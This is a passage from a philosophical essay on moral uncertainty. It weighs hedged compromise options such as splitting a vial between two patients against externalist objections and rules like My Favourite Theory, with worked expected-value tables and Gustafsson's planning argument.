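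Ruth and Susan would also view their choices differently on reflection. Like Simon at the party, Ruth cannot justify to herself what she is doing. Susan can, because she thinks splitting the vial is the best way to respond to her uncertainty. But she does not think it is the best act, so she cannot endorse it in every respect. She endorses it the way Jill endorses prescribing the safe drug, knowing that with more information she would do something else.

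Susan and Ruth differ most clearly in how they would respond to learning which theory is true. Susan would do what that theory required, and she would pay to find out which it was, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest in their example of the letter from her future self. Ruth would gain nothing from a letter confirming T1, because her problem is not a lack of information.

People can still use hedging to disguise weakness of will. Alice, who was choosing between spending £20 on a restaurant meal and donating it for bed nets, might buy a cheaper meal and donate the rest. That could be a sincere compromise between two moral theories. But if she took the less demanding theory seriously only because she was hungry, a contrary desire is affecting her choice through her credences. One way to check is to see if she also hedges when doing so means giving up something she wants.

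### Treating wrongness as decisive

None of this fully answers the worry that something is amiss in thinking "this is wrong" and going ahead. Most people treat the matter as settled once they conclude that an act is wrong, but Susan accepts that conclusion and then asks how wrong the act is compared with the alternatives. A critic could say that she treats wrongness as something to minimize, when its proper role is to rule acts out.

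R. M. Hare's view of moral judgement suggests a strong version of this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account of evaluative judgements implies that nobody can really be akratic. If that is right, a person who freely splits the vial does not sincerely judge, in the sense that guides action, that she ought not to. She may call it wrong, but the word no longer has its usual connection with what she does.

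Susan could reply that she has not ignored wrongness, since she splits the vial to avoid the risk of a much more serious wrong. But the critic can answer that she would have a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing wrong if she gave the whole vial to either patient, and that someone whose main concern was to avoid wrongdoing would take that chance rather than split the vial.

The strength of this criticism depends on what "wrong" means in the theories. If they are maximizing theories, an option can be wrong for falling one point short of the best, and it would be strange to risk a patient's life for a chance of avoiding that. So in the Susan case it is reasonable not to treat every wrong as decisive. The criticism is more serious if the hedged option is wrong under both theories because it violates someone's rights. Someone who says "this violates his rights, but only slightly" may not be taking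 rights seriously, and she could carry the habit over to choices where she is certain that an act is forbidden.

Even so, Susan would be akratic only if she did wrong after learning which option is right, and she would not do this. The only reason she does not treat wrongness as decisive is that she cannot tell which of her options is permissible.

One could also accept that Susan is akratic but deny that this makes her irrational. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that akratic actions are often irrational or blameworthy but need not be. He considers a person whose values differ between work and home, so that at work she tends to care a little more about her career than her family. Sebo thinks she can reach one judgement from the standpoint of "part of me" and another from the standpoint of "me", and can rationally act on the first.

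This defence does not quite fit Susan. It might suit a doctor who gave Charlotte the whole vial because part of her believed T2, even though splitting it seemed best given everything she believed. Susan's belief in T1 supports one act and her belief in T2 supports another, but she splits the vial, which seems best when she takes both beliefs into account.

Susan's best defence is the comparison with Jill. If akrasia means doing anything one is certain one objectively ought not to do, then Jill is akratic when she prescribes the safe drug, and rationality sometimes requires akrasia. If akrasia is irrational by definition, neither doctor is akratic merely because she is certain that a better option exists. A critic who condemns Susan but not Jill needs a reason to think that doubt about morality should not affect our choices in the way that doubt about drugs does.

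## Whether moral doubt should change what one does at all

*Externalism* about moral uncertainty is the view that what a person ought to do does not depend on her beliefs about which moral theory is true. Externalists agree that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug, since she cannot tell which of the others is lethal. But they think Susan ought to do what the true moral theory requires, regardless of her doubts about the moral status of chimpanzees.

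In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) calls her version of the view *Actualism*. She accepts that there is a subjective "ought", but thinks it usually depends only on a person's beliefs about non-moral facts and on the moral theory that is actually true.

Two of her cases show the difference. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting, but she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She plainly ought not to shoot. In the other case, a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

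Under MEC, the father should break his promise if the wrong the speaker alleges would be more than nine times as serious as breaking it. Harman thinks he ought to teach his daughter however serious the speaker says that wrong is, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

### Caring about right and wrong as such

Brian Weatherson defends externalism in *Running Risks Morally* (2014) and in the book *Normative Externalism* (2019). His 2014 argument concerns the motives of people who hedge. Sepielli reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016).

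Weatherson compares two people taking a risk. Carla is baking a cake and thinks the powder she is about to add is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha is choosing dinner and thinks eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Carla does wrong if she adds the powder, even if it turns out to be sweetener. According to Weatherson, Martha does wrong by eating steak only if eating meat really is wrong.

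He thinks Martha has no good motive for refusing the steak. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if eating meat is permissible, she does not have to. Her only motive for refusing would be a concern for morality as such. Michael Smith had already called this kind of motive a fetish in 1994. Smith held that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, and not just about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call concern for rightness as such *de dicto*, and concern for the things that make acts right *de re*.

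Weatherson also gives an example about self-interest. A man is deciding whether to stop at an art gallery on his way home. He is confident that it would do him no good, but he has a slight credence in a theory on which appreciating art is part of living well. Weatherson thinks that this credence gives him no reason to stop, and that stopping for the sake of his well-being as such would be unhealthy.

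Sepielli replies that Martha might refuse the steak for the cow's sake. She can do this without being certain that the cow's interests matter, just as she could drive to a shop without being certain it was open. Smith himself allows that how strongly a moral judgement motivates someone depends partly on how confident they are in it. Martha might also have a more specific moral concern, such as not wanting to do something tantamount to murder. Weatherson accepts that such concerns need not be fetishistic, but he considers only the risk of displaying a vice, which other considerations can easily outweigh.

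Sepielli doubts that a concern for rightness as such would be bad, even if hedging required it. Smith was criticizing people who have no other ultimate motive. A person could act directly out of concern for others when she is confident about what matters, and rely on a concern for rightness only when she is not. If she knowingly ignored her uncertainty, she would be taking what Sepielli calls a "leap of faith", which is hardly a better motive.

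His most basic objection is that what a person ought to do does not depend on the quality of her motives. We do not tell someone to avoid an otherwise advisable act just because she could only do it from a bad motive. Choosing acts to keep one's motives pure would be a stranger fetish than the one Weatherson describes.

Weatherson accepts that it is often good to think more about a moral question before acting. Sepielli takes this as strong evidence that moral doubt matters, because further thought would be pointless if there were nothing to be unsure about. Weatherson replies that people who deliberate are trying to reconcile their values, and need not be motivated by rightness as such. Sepielli asks why a desire to reconcile one's values is any less of a fetish than a desire to do what is right as such.

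Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, responds without denying that motives matter. She takes the objection to be about *moral worth*, the credit a person deserves for an act. On the account she considers, an act has moral worth only if the person's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it. A hedger might seem to fail this test by ignoring those reasons or by caring too much about the mere label "right".

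Hicks argues that obstacles to acting well create moral reasons of their own. If a corrupt politician is blocking just laws, voters have a reason to remove him or, if they cannot, to look for another way to promote just laws. Moral doubt is also an obstacle, so it gives a person a reason to resolve it and, if she cannot, sometimes a reason to hedge. A person who hedges for that reason is responding to a moral reason, as the account requires.

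### Does the objection apply to the hedged option?

Martha is sure that ordering the tofu is permissible. Susan has no option that she is sure is permissible if anything short of the best is wrong, so the objection might seem stronger in her case.

Hicks's defence does not obviously cover Susan. Hicks ranks a person's strategies by how likely they are to achieve her aim, which in the example of eating meat is to act permissibly. By that measure, splitting the vial is Susan's worst strategy, because it has no chance of being permissible, while giving all of it to either patient has a 50 per cent chance. Hicks allows that there may be a better way to rank strategies, and Susan's case needs one that takes account of how far an act falls short of being permissible.

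But it is hard to accuse Susan of caring only about doing the right thing, because someone who cared only about that would give one patient the whole vial and hope that was right, rather than split it. Susan's motive could simply be concern for both patients. Under T1, she has a reason to prefer splitting the vial to giving Charlotte all of it, because Anne would survive, and under T2, she has a reason to prefer splitting it to giving Anne all of it, because Charlotte would survive.

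Suppose Susan never thinks about moral theories but cares half as much about Charlotte's welfare as about Anne's. She then gives each option the same value it has under MEC, without caring about rightness as such. Weatherson could object that she cares too much about Charlotte if T1 is true and too little if T2 is true. Even if that is so, her mistake is about how much to care for a chimpanzee, and she is not making a fetish of morality.

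The objection has more force when it is unclear how to compare two theories. Someone deciding whether to dangle George's legs over the trolley track might care directly about both his rights and the strangers' lives but still not know how much weight to give each. To decide, she may have to think about moral importance in general, which is closer to the motive Weatherson criticizes.

### Moral ignorance as an excuse

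Harman objects to hedging because of what it implies about blame. She assumes that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she subjectively ought not to have done it. Her argument is then:

1. If what people subjectively ought to do depends on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and is blameless if she does.
2. Being certain of a false moral view is not an excuse.
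3. So what people subjectively ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs in this way.

She illustrates the issue with Bernard, a slaveholder in the early nineteenth century. He is 90 per cent sure that he is required to beat his slaves when they disobey, though he thinks it would not be seriously wrong to refrain. Having heard some abolitionist speeches, he is also 10 per cent sure that beating them is deeply wrong. He should not beat them on either MEC or Harman's view, but for different reasons. Under MEC, if Bernard lost his doubts, he should carry on with the beatings. Harman thinks he should stop because he knows what he is doing to these people, and it is wrong.

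Geyer (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* that defenders of hedging cannot avoid the problem by saying the rule is only for people who have doubts. A person could be divided between several false theories that all rank the same terrible act first, and every rule for moral uncertainty would then require her to do it.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, proposes a version of moral uncertaintism based on epistemic probabilities rather than the agent's credences. Epistemic probabilities are the ones we mention when we say "there's a slight chance that this is wrong". Sepielli thinks the epistemic probability that women have a "proper role" which excludes driving is about zero, whatever the father believes, so the father gets no support for refusing to teach his daughter to drive.

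This gives a better verdict on the father but may not help him decide. He would say the conservative view has a 10 per cent chance of being correct and would be guided by that judgement. Sepielli can say that the father is mistaken about the probability, but the father cannot see this.

Geyer responds by treating the "ought" in rules like MEC as an "ought" of rationality. A person can then do what is rational given her moral beliefs and still deserve moral blame. On this reading, Harman's first premise is false. Geyer claims that Harman's argument works only against a small group of views that nobody defends.

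Geyer also questions the second premise. Two of Harman's examples involve people convinced that a mob hit or a revenge killing is justified. Geyer suspects we blame them because their beliefs seem unjustified. He is less inclined to blame them when he imagines that everyone they grew up around, including every moral authority they knew, approved of such killings. He thinks a person with a well-justified but mistaken view about abortion would not be culpable for acting on it. In contrast, Harman (2017) maintains in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* that failing to realize a moral truth is not generally an excuse.

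If the "ought" no longer settles questions of blame, we might wonder why we need it. Harman argues that an "ought" based on moral beliefs alone would be uninteresting. She compares it to a case in which Nora knows that Tom says the earth is only 6,000 years old, and also that scientists agree it is much older. There is a sense in which Nora ought to believe Tom if we consider only his testimony, but that sense is useless.

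Sepielli thinks the "ought" that takes account of moral doubt is useful because it identifies a person's "best try" at doing what she has objective reason to do. Actualism cannot identify Susan's best try, since she does not know which theory is true. An act she knows is suboptimal can still be her best try if she is aiming to do as well as she can, and not only to do what is best. Similarly, prescribing the safe drug is a good way to try to help John, even though it will not cure him completely.

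### Comparing theories

Brian Hedden criticizes hedging for a different reason. Sepielli lists him among the philosophers who think we cannot maximize expected value across moral theories, or should not try, because intertheoretic comparisons are meaningless. Harman's example of such a comparison is whether letting five people die is as bad on utilitarianism as killing one to save them is on Kantianism.

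This objection threatens MEC's recommendation of a hedged option more than it supports externalism. Without comparisons between theories, MEC has no basis for selecting H, but other ways of responding to moral doubt do not need them. My Favourite Theory needs only credences. Dominance needs only each theory's own ranking, and it still implies that the diner in MacAskill and Ord's example should choose the risotto over the foie gras. Anyone who accepts that advice already thinks that moral doubt can affect what a person ought to do.

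Susan's case is also fairly safe from the objection. Someone who thinks that even T1 and T2 cannot be compared has to explain why Anne's survival could not matter equally on both.

### When facts depend on morality

Externalism has its own problem when a person's beliefs about the facts depend on her beliefs about morality. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski argued in 2020 that it can then recommend an option that is certain to be worse than an alternative.

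A donor is evenly divided between a theory on which only pleasure has value and one on which only knowledge does. She can fund a school, which is worth 10 on both theories, or a secret project that will produce either pleasure or knowledge but not both. The project is worth 100 if it produces the one that has value and 0 otherwise. An infallible adviser tells her that it will produce the worthless one.

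The donor still thinks it equally likely that the project will produce pleasure or knowledge. Suppose that only pleasure has value. An externalist who combines this truth with the donor's beliefs about the facts will say that the project has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and that the donor should fund it. The calculation is the same if only knowledge has value, so the externalist recommends the project whichever theory is true, even though the donor is certain that it is worthless and that the school is better.

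The donor avoids this mistake if she applies MEC to each combination of facts and moral theory that she thinks possible. Either pleasure has value and the project produces knowledge, or knowledge has value and the project produces pleasure. The project is worth 0 in both cases, so she should fund the school. If she instead calculated the project's expected value on each theory and then averaged the results, she would make the same mistake as the externalist.

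An externalist could try to avoid the problem by using the probability of each fact given the true theory. If only pleasure has value, the project is certain to produce knowledge, so this method correctly favours the school. But it has terrible results in a variant of Jill's case. Suppose she learns that drug B is the cure if T1 is true and drug C is the cure if T2 is true, and she thinks T1 and T2 equally likely. If T1 is in fact true, B counts as certain to cure John under the revised method, so Jill should prescribe it, even though for all she knows it will kill him. Externalists wanted to agree with everyone else that she should prescribe the safe drug.

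Unlike Susan, who cannot tell which option is better than splitting the vial, the donor knows that the school is better, so she has no excuse for choosing the project.

### Two kinds of doubt in similar cases

Field's case for treating moral and factual doubt alike begins with two moral versions of the drug case.

In Voting, Bill must choose between the Equality Party, the Freedom Party and the Other Party, and his vote will directly affect the result. The first two parties each promote the ideal in their name and sacrifice the other ideal. Depending on which ideal matters more, one of these parties would be very good for the country and the other would be disastrous. The Other Party would do little for either ideal but no great harm. Field thinks Bill should vote for the Other Party if he cannot tell which ideal is more important.

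In Amputation, Tanishka's patient has Body Integrity Identity Disorder and feels as if his healthy left leg is not his own. She can amputate it, or refuse and keep him under surveillance so that he does not attempt the operation himself. She can also refer him for therapy, which will probably relieve some of his symptoms but is unlikely to cure him. Tanishka does not know whether respecting his autonomy matters more here than avoiding harm, so Field thinks she should choose therapy.

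Weatherson's objection about motives is particularly weak in Tanishka's case. She is certain that autonomy and avoiding harm both matter, and is unsure only about their relative importance. She can be motivated by autonomy and avoiding harm themselves, as Sepielli points out about a medical review board with the same doubt.

An externalist can still deny that Bill and Tanishka should play safe. Field therefore considers three reasons for thinking that moral doubt is different and offers another explanation for each.

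One objection to letting moral doubt change what one does is that it seems permissible for Martha to eat steak despite her doubts about whether eating meat is wrong. Field replies that we also let people take small risks for pleasure when they are uncertain about the facts, such as driving to an art gallery even though they might kill someone on the way. Martha's case also involves low stakes, and she has studied the question carefully. We might be less forgiving if she were deciding whether to eat meat for the rest of her life, or if she were confident only because she had never looked at the arguments.

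Huckleberry Finn seems to provide a stronger reason to doubt that acting against one's moral beliefs is reckless. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and we praise him for it. If he were reckless, he should deserve blame. Field answers that Huck deserves praise for responding to Jim's humanity, even if his recklessness counts against him. She imagines a cousin, Tuck, who shares Huck's moral beliefs and helps a slave escape purely to spite the owner. Tuck also does the right thing but does not deserve praise.

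Finally, a general policy of moral caution might seem to condemn reformers such as Rosa Parks. Since many people in their communities disagree with them, perhaps reformers should doubt their own views and act cautiously. Field responds that disagreement should reduce a person's confidence only if those who disagree have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Defenders of an unjust society may be biased or ignore relevant evidence, so a reformer can be justifiably confident that its defenders are wrong.

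These explanations make it harder to argue for externalism from our reactions to particular cases, but they do not show that it is false. The positive case for treating the two kinds of doubt alike depends on the judgment that Bill and Tanishka should play safe, which an externalist may not share.

### Blame for hedging and for gambling

Suppose two doctors are each in Susan's position, and T1 is true. One splits the vial, knowing that this is wrong. The other gives all of it to Anne on a hunch, and so does the right thing. It is not obvious which of them deserves more blame.

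On Harman's view, the gambler did what she subjectively ought to do, so she cannot be blameworthy. The hedger may be blameworthy, because she gave up a point of Anne's welfare for something worthless, although the loss is very small. If T2 were true, the gambler would have let Charlotte die, and Harman's view would allow us to blame her much more than the hedger. So externalism can give opposite verdicts on two people who had the same doubts and made the same choice, if the hunch was right in one person's case and wrong in the other's.

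Graham would blame Jill for gambling even if she happened to pick the cure. If moral doubt works the same way, the lucky doctor is the more blameworthy of the two, because she ignored what she thought was a 50 per cent chance that Charlotte's life mattered as much as Anne's.

Her motives may complicate this verdict. If she acted out of love for Anne, we might admire that love while criticizing her recklessness, as Field suggests we do with Huck. If she only wanted a chance to be completely in the right, there is less to admire.

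However, a person who hedges can still be blameworthy. Suppose Bernard compromises between his belief in slavery and his doubts about it by beating his slaves less severely. He would deserve less blame than if he had changed nothing, but his remaining sympathy for slavery does not excuse the beatings. Geyer's view can explain how Bernard and the doctor who splits the vial could differ in blameworthiness even if both compromises were rational given their credences. The doctor has a good excuse if her evidence about chimpanzees is balanced, but Bernard has no comparable justification for his credence in a theory that permits slavery.

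### What people outside philosophy think

Theisen tested some of these ideas in his 2024 psychology dissertation at Heidelberg University, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. He and Markus Germar first developed a questionnaire to find out whether people distinguish moral doubt from factual doubt. They asked 265 people about moral questions from their own lives and then gave 402 others eight invented scenarios. In both groups, uncertainty about values was separate from uncertainty about information and consequences.

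But people did not generally think of moral doubt as philosophers do. When Theisen asked in two further studies what it means to be uncertain about a moral question, few participants took it to be uncertainty about an objective moral fact. In the first study, the most common answer was that the person has conflicting feelings or attitudes. In the second, which used revised wording, participants took the uncertainty to be about what their own or their culture's values were in more than two thirds of cases. Someone who thinks of moral doubt this way may find the comparison with Jill's drugs less natural.

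The dissertation also includes an experiment on blame, later published in a journal as *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* (Theisen and Andow 2026). In the dissertation's version, 251 participants each chose five acts they considered wrong from a list of 39 that included eating meat. They rated how much they blamed someone who often did each act, then learned more about the person and could revise their ratings.

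In four of the five cases, participants learned that the person thought the act was permissible. These cases varied in whether she had made a reasonable effort to form a correct view and whether her evidence favoured the false view. In the fifth case, the control, participants learned only that nobody knew what she thought about the act.

Moral ignorance had no overall effect as an excuse. On a 100-point scale, average blame fell by about 1.5 points in the control case and by less than 0.1 points in the cases of moral ignorance. It fell most when the person had made an effort and had misleading evidence, but this fall did not differ significantly from the one in the control case. When the evidence favoured the correct view, participants blamed the person slightly more than in the control case.

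Participants who thought a person was less to blame for her false belief also tended to blame her less for her act. This fits Geyer's suggestion that *justified* ignorance can be an excuse, although these results seem at first to support Harman's claim that moral ignorance is no excuse. The experiment could not fully test Geyer's suggestion, because participants rarely considered the false beliefs blameless. Even for the most difficult moral questions, the estimated blame for a false belief was about 60 out of 100.

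The experiment also has little bearing on Susan's case, because the people it described were sure of a false moral view and were not hedging. A study by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), which Theisen discusses, is closer to hers. They gave people dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others and included intermediate options, which participants often preferred to either extreme. But Theisen points out that the study could not distinguish people who thought a compromise was the best option from people who chose it because they were unsure which extreme was right.

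## Rules that refuse the hedged option, and what refusing costs

A person can accept that moral doubt should affect what she does and still refuse to do anything she is sure is wrong. Two well-known rules require this refusal. Under *My Favourite Theory*, she follows the theory she thinks most likely to be true and may choose any option it permits. Under *My Favourite Option*, she chooses the option most likely to be permissible.

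My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option cannot select an option that every theory forbids, as long as each theory permits something. Under My Favourite Theory, an agent chooses an option that her favourite theory permits. My Favourite Option in effect scores each option by her total credence in the theories that permit it, so an option that every theory forbids scores 0 and at least one other option scores more.

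Both rules therefore allow Susan, who is evenly divided between T1 and T2, to give the whole vial to either patient, but forbid her to split it. Giving it all to Anne has a 0.5 chance of being permissible, as does giving it all to Charlotte, while splitting it has none. If her credence in T1 rose to 51 per cent, both rules would require her to give Anne the whole vial.

The rules reject the hedged option because it is certain to be wrong, not because it is a compromise. Under the revised versions of T1 and T2 that permit any option within five points of the best, My Favourite Option would require Susan to split the vial.

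### The case for following one theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in a 2014 paper. Gustafsson explains in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that the rule fits the way many people already handle moral doubt. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to follow the matching theory. The rule also needs no intertheoretic comparisons, because someone who follows T1 only has to know what T1 permits.

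Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that My Favourite Theory avoids a kind of inconsistency over time that affects My Favourite Option. MacAskill and Ord illustrate the problem with Ursula, who has 33 per cent credence in each of T1 and T2 and 34 per cent in T3. She starts with option A and gets three chances to swap what she has for something else. The table shows how many points each swap gains or loses on each theory:

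| Swap | Change on T1 | Change on T2 | Change on T3 | Credence in theories that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | -3 | +1 | +1 | 67% |
| B for C | +1 | +1 | -3 | 66% |
| C for A′ | +1 | -3 | +1 | 67% |
| All three together | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0% |

Each swap is an improvement according to two of the three theories, so under My Favourite Option she should make it. But after all three swaps she has A′, which is one point worse than A on every theory. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump* or *value pump*.

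Under My Favourite Theory, Ursula stops after the first swap. T3 is the theory she finds most probable, by one percentage point, and it ranks B above every other option, so she keeps B. The rule can lead her in a circle only if the theory she follows ranks options inconsistently.

Gustafsson and Torpman repaired two faults in the simple version of the rule, one of which concerns ties. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. He could follow the pro-life view on Wednesday by sabotaging an abortion clinic, then follow the pro-choice view on Thursday by punishing himself for it. Under the repaired rule, he may not switch to the view he has just violated.

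The other fault appears when the favourite theory permits several options. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a guest essay, objects that someone who slightly favours common-sense morality would eat meat in a restaurant and so run a risk of wrongdoing that she could easily avoid. If her favourite theory permits both the meat and the vegetarian dish, the repaired rule has her follow a less credible theory in choosing between them, so she should order the vegetarian one.

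### How finely to divide theories

A harder problem for My Favourite Theory is that its recommendations depend on how theories are counted. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. Then she realizes that there are two slightly different versions of her utilitarianism, and she gives each 30 per cent credence. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, so she should not kill, although she has learned nothing that makes killing seem less justified.

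Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one if and only if the person is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This settles how many theories Sophie has but causes a problem for Tracy, who is 98 per cent sure of *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Tracy does not know exactly how much more they matter, so she divides her credence equally among 98 versions, with 1 per cent in each, and has the other 2 per cent in utilitarianism. On every version of prioritarianism, she should choose an equal distribution over an unequal one with a slightly larger total. But she might face a rare case in which the versions disagree, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she should choose the unequal distribution.

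Gustafsson responds with a dilemma. If the complaint is that Tracy's choice is almost certainly wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option or a similar rule, which again exposes the chooser to value pumps. If the complaint is that the 98 versions should be grouped together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it.

However, a rule that groups theories may still recommend hedging. If the versions in a group disagree, a person needs some way to choose between them. Tarsney's *Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory* combines theories wherever their content makes them comparable, then follows the most credible group. T1 and T2 agree about Anne's welfare and differ only about Charlotte's, so they plausibly belong in one group. Combining them by expected choiceworthiness favours splitting the vial.

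### Stakes and Jackson cases

The standard objection to both rules is that they ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord describe a person who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She has 51 per cent credence in a theory on which harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm, and 49 per cent in one on which it is much worse. Under both rules she should harm them, even though that is gravely wrong if the second theory is true, and doing nothing is only slightly wrong if the first is.

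Lloyd makes the same objection in a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, using the Jackson case described earlier. Both rules require X in that case, even though the compromise has a far higher expected choiceworthiness.

Gustafsson replies that objections like these depend on comparing wrongs across theories, and that such comparisons seem arbitrary because moral theories typically don't include a rate for converting one theory's units into another's. For example, if a unit of average welfare counts the same as a unit of total welfare, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices when weighed against total utilitarianism. But he thinks any other rate would seem arbitrary and even less plausible. Without a rate, nobody can claim that more is at stake on one theory than on the other.

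This reply is weaker in a Jackson case, because the safe option does well by each theory's own standards. Suppose Susan tosses a coin to decide which patient gets the vial. The toss is worth 25 points on T1 and 75 on T2, while splitting the vial is worth 49 and 98. Splitting scores higher on both theories, whatever the exchange rate between their points.

A defender can answer that Susan should not toss a coin either. Each theory ranks the toss below giving the vial to a particular patient, so tossing is as certain to be wrong as splitting. On this view, she should follow one theory. But which theory she follows will depend on the arguments she happens to come across, and Gustafsson gave up the rule because of a problem he found with this dependence.

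### A series of choices that every theory ranks lower

In his case, a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.5 + ε, where 0 < ε < 0.25. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

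My Favourite Theory tells her to be bold whichever theory the paper supports. To find what this plan is worth if T1 is true, Gustafsson first works out how likely the paper is to support T1 in that case. She thinks the paper equally likely to support either theory, so the probability is

P(supports T1 | T1) = P(T1 | supports T1) × P(supports T1) / P(T1) = (0.5 + ε) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 + ε

The expected value of always being bold, if T1 is true, is therefore

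(0.5 + ε) × 5 + (0.5 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

This is less than 4, because ε is less than 0.25, and always playing safe is worth exactly 4. The calculation for T2 is the same. If ε is 0.1, so that the paper raises her credence in one theory to 60 per cent, her four possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Expected value if T1 is true | Expected value if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always be bold | 3.4 | 3.4 |
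| Be bold only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Be bold only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always play safe | 4 | 4 |

Each figure assumes that one theory is true and uses only that theory's units, so a defender of My Favourite Theory cannot dismiss the result as an arbitrary comparison between theories. Before she reads anything, the person can be certain that always playing safe has a higher expected value than the plan she will follow.

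She never faces a hedged option in this case, because she has only two options once she has read the paper. But if we compare whole plans, always playing safe is a hedged option, since each theory ranks a different plan first. By following her favourite theory at each step, she ends up with a plan that both theories rank below always playing safe.

One way out is *resolute choice*, settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. Neither theory would then permit a plan to be bold in both situations. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore the new argument, which does not seem morally conscientious. He also sees no reason why her credences at one earlier time should govern everything she does later.

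Her options depend on what the paper argues, which is slightly odd. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer case, where a random event determines her options after she has read the paper. My Favourite Theory requires a plan worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, when a plan worth 6 on each is available. The required plan is worse on both theories if ε is less than a third.

The argument is simpler still when a hedged option is available. Suppose Susan will read a paper that raises her credence in T1 or T2 to 75 per cent, and her three options will be the same whatever it argues. Under My Favourite Theory, she will give everything to Anne if it supports T1 and everything to Charlotte if it supports T2. The expected value of this plan is

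- if T1 is true, 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 0 = 37.5
- if T2 is true, 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5

Planning to split the vial whatever the paper argues is worth 49 on T1 and 98 on T2. This plan remains better on both theories as long as the paper leaves her less than 96 per cent confident of the theory it supports. So there is an argument for planning to hedge that doesn't require comparing T1's units with T2's.

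My Favourite Option gives the same advice as My Favourite Theory in these cases, so it has the same problem. Gustafsson argues that this is a general problem for rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. If all we can know about a choice is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible, it is hard to see how a conscientious person could avoid following the more credible one. Doing that every time leads to the worse plan, unless her choice depends on options she can no longer reach. MEC avoids the problem if she keeps the exchange rate between the theories fixed.

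### Maximizing, but never doing what is certain to be wrong

Someone who accepts this argument could discard any option that all her theories forbid, then maximize expected choiceworthiness among the rest. This rule still takes account of stakes, and it departs from MEC only when MEC selects an option that is certain to be wrong.

The numbers from the drug case show how much is lost by making the exception. Suppose X is worth 100 on T1 and -100 on T2, Y is worth the reverse, and H is worth 90 on both. Suppose also that both theories forbid any option worse than the best one, and that the person has equal credence in each theory.

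| Available options | Best on T1 | Best on T2 | The rule selects | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and H | X | H | H | 90 |
| X, H and Y | X | Y | X or Y | 0 |

When only X and H are available, T2 permits H, so the rule selects it. If Y is added, it is 10 points better than H according to T2. Both theories now forbid H, so the person has to choose between X and Y, which are both gambles. Adding Y therefore reduces the expected choiceworthiness of her choice from 90 to 0.

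Suppose she can therefore have Y removed by giving up 10 points on each theory. If she does, she will choose H and end up with 80 on both. If she does not, she will choose X or Y. Having Y removed is not certain to be wrong, because T2 ranks the result above X and T1 ranks it above Y. Under the rule, she should therefore have Y removed, even though she could have chosen H at the outset and got 90 on both theories. If she applied the rule to whole plans, she would not give up the 10 points, but she would end up with X or Y.

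She violates *contraction consistency*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms of expected utility theory. If she may choose an option from a set, she must also be allowed to choose it from any smaller set of those options that still contains it. The rule she follows lets her choose X from X, H and Y, but not from X and H.

A defender can reply that wrongness depends on the alternatives. A doctor who gives a patient a painkiller does wrong if she has a cure in her bag, but not if she has nothing better. Y makes H wrong on T2 in the same way, so a rule about wrongness should take Y into account.

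This explains why the rule discards H, but not why X becomes acceptable. The doctor who has the cure gives it to the patient, and the cure is the option that made the painkiller wrong. T1 and T2 each satisfy contraction consistency because a new option changes what a maximizing theory requires only if it is better than every other option. But someone following the rule may switch from H to X, which was already available and is no better than before.

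With 51 per cent credence in T1, she has to switch to X, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 2, compared with -2 for Y. The presence of Y then lowers her expected choiceworthiness by 88 points, although she would never choose it. How much better Y is than H on T2 hardly matters either. At even credence, a Y that beat H by a hundredth of a point on T2 would still reduce her expected choiceworthiness from 90 to 0.

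Narrowing the exception to options that every theory prohibits, regardless of the alternatives, would avoid the reversal. Whether H is acceptable would then not depend on whether Y is available. But this version rules out very few hedges. It allows Susan to split the vial, and it does not rule out dangling George's legs over the trolley track, because on one of the two theories that is wrong only because pushing him would save more people.

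### What a defender of refusal can still claim

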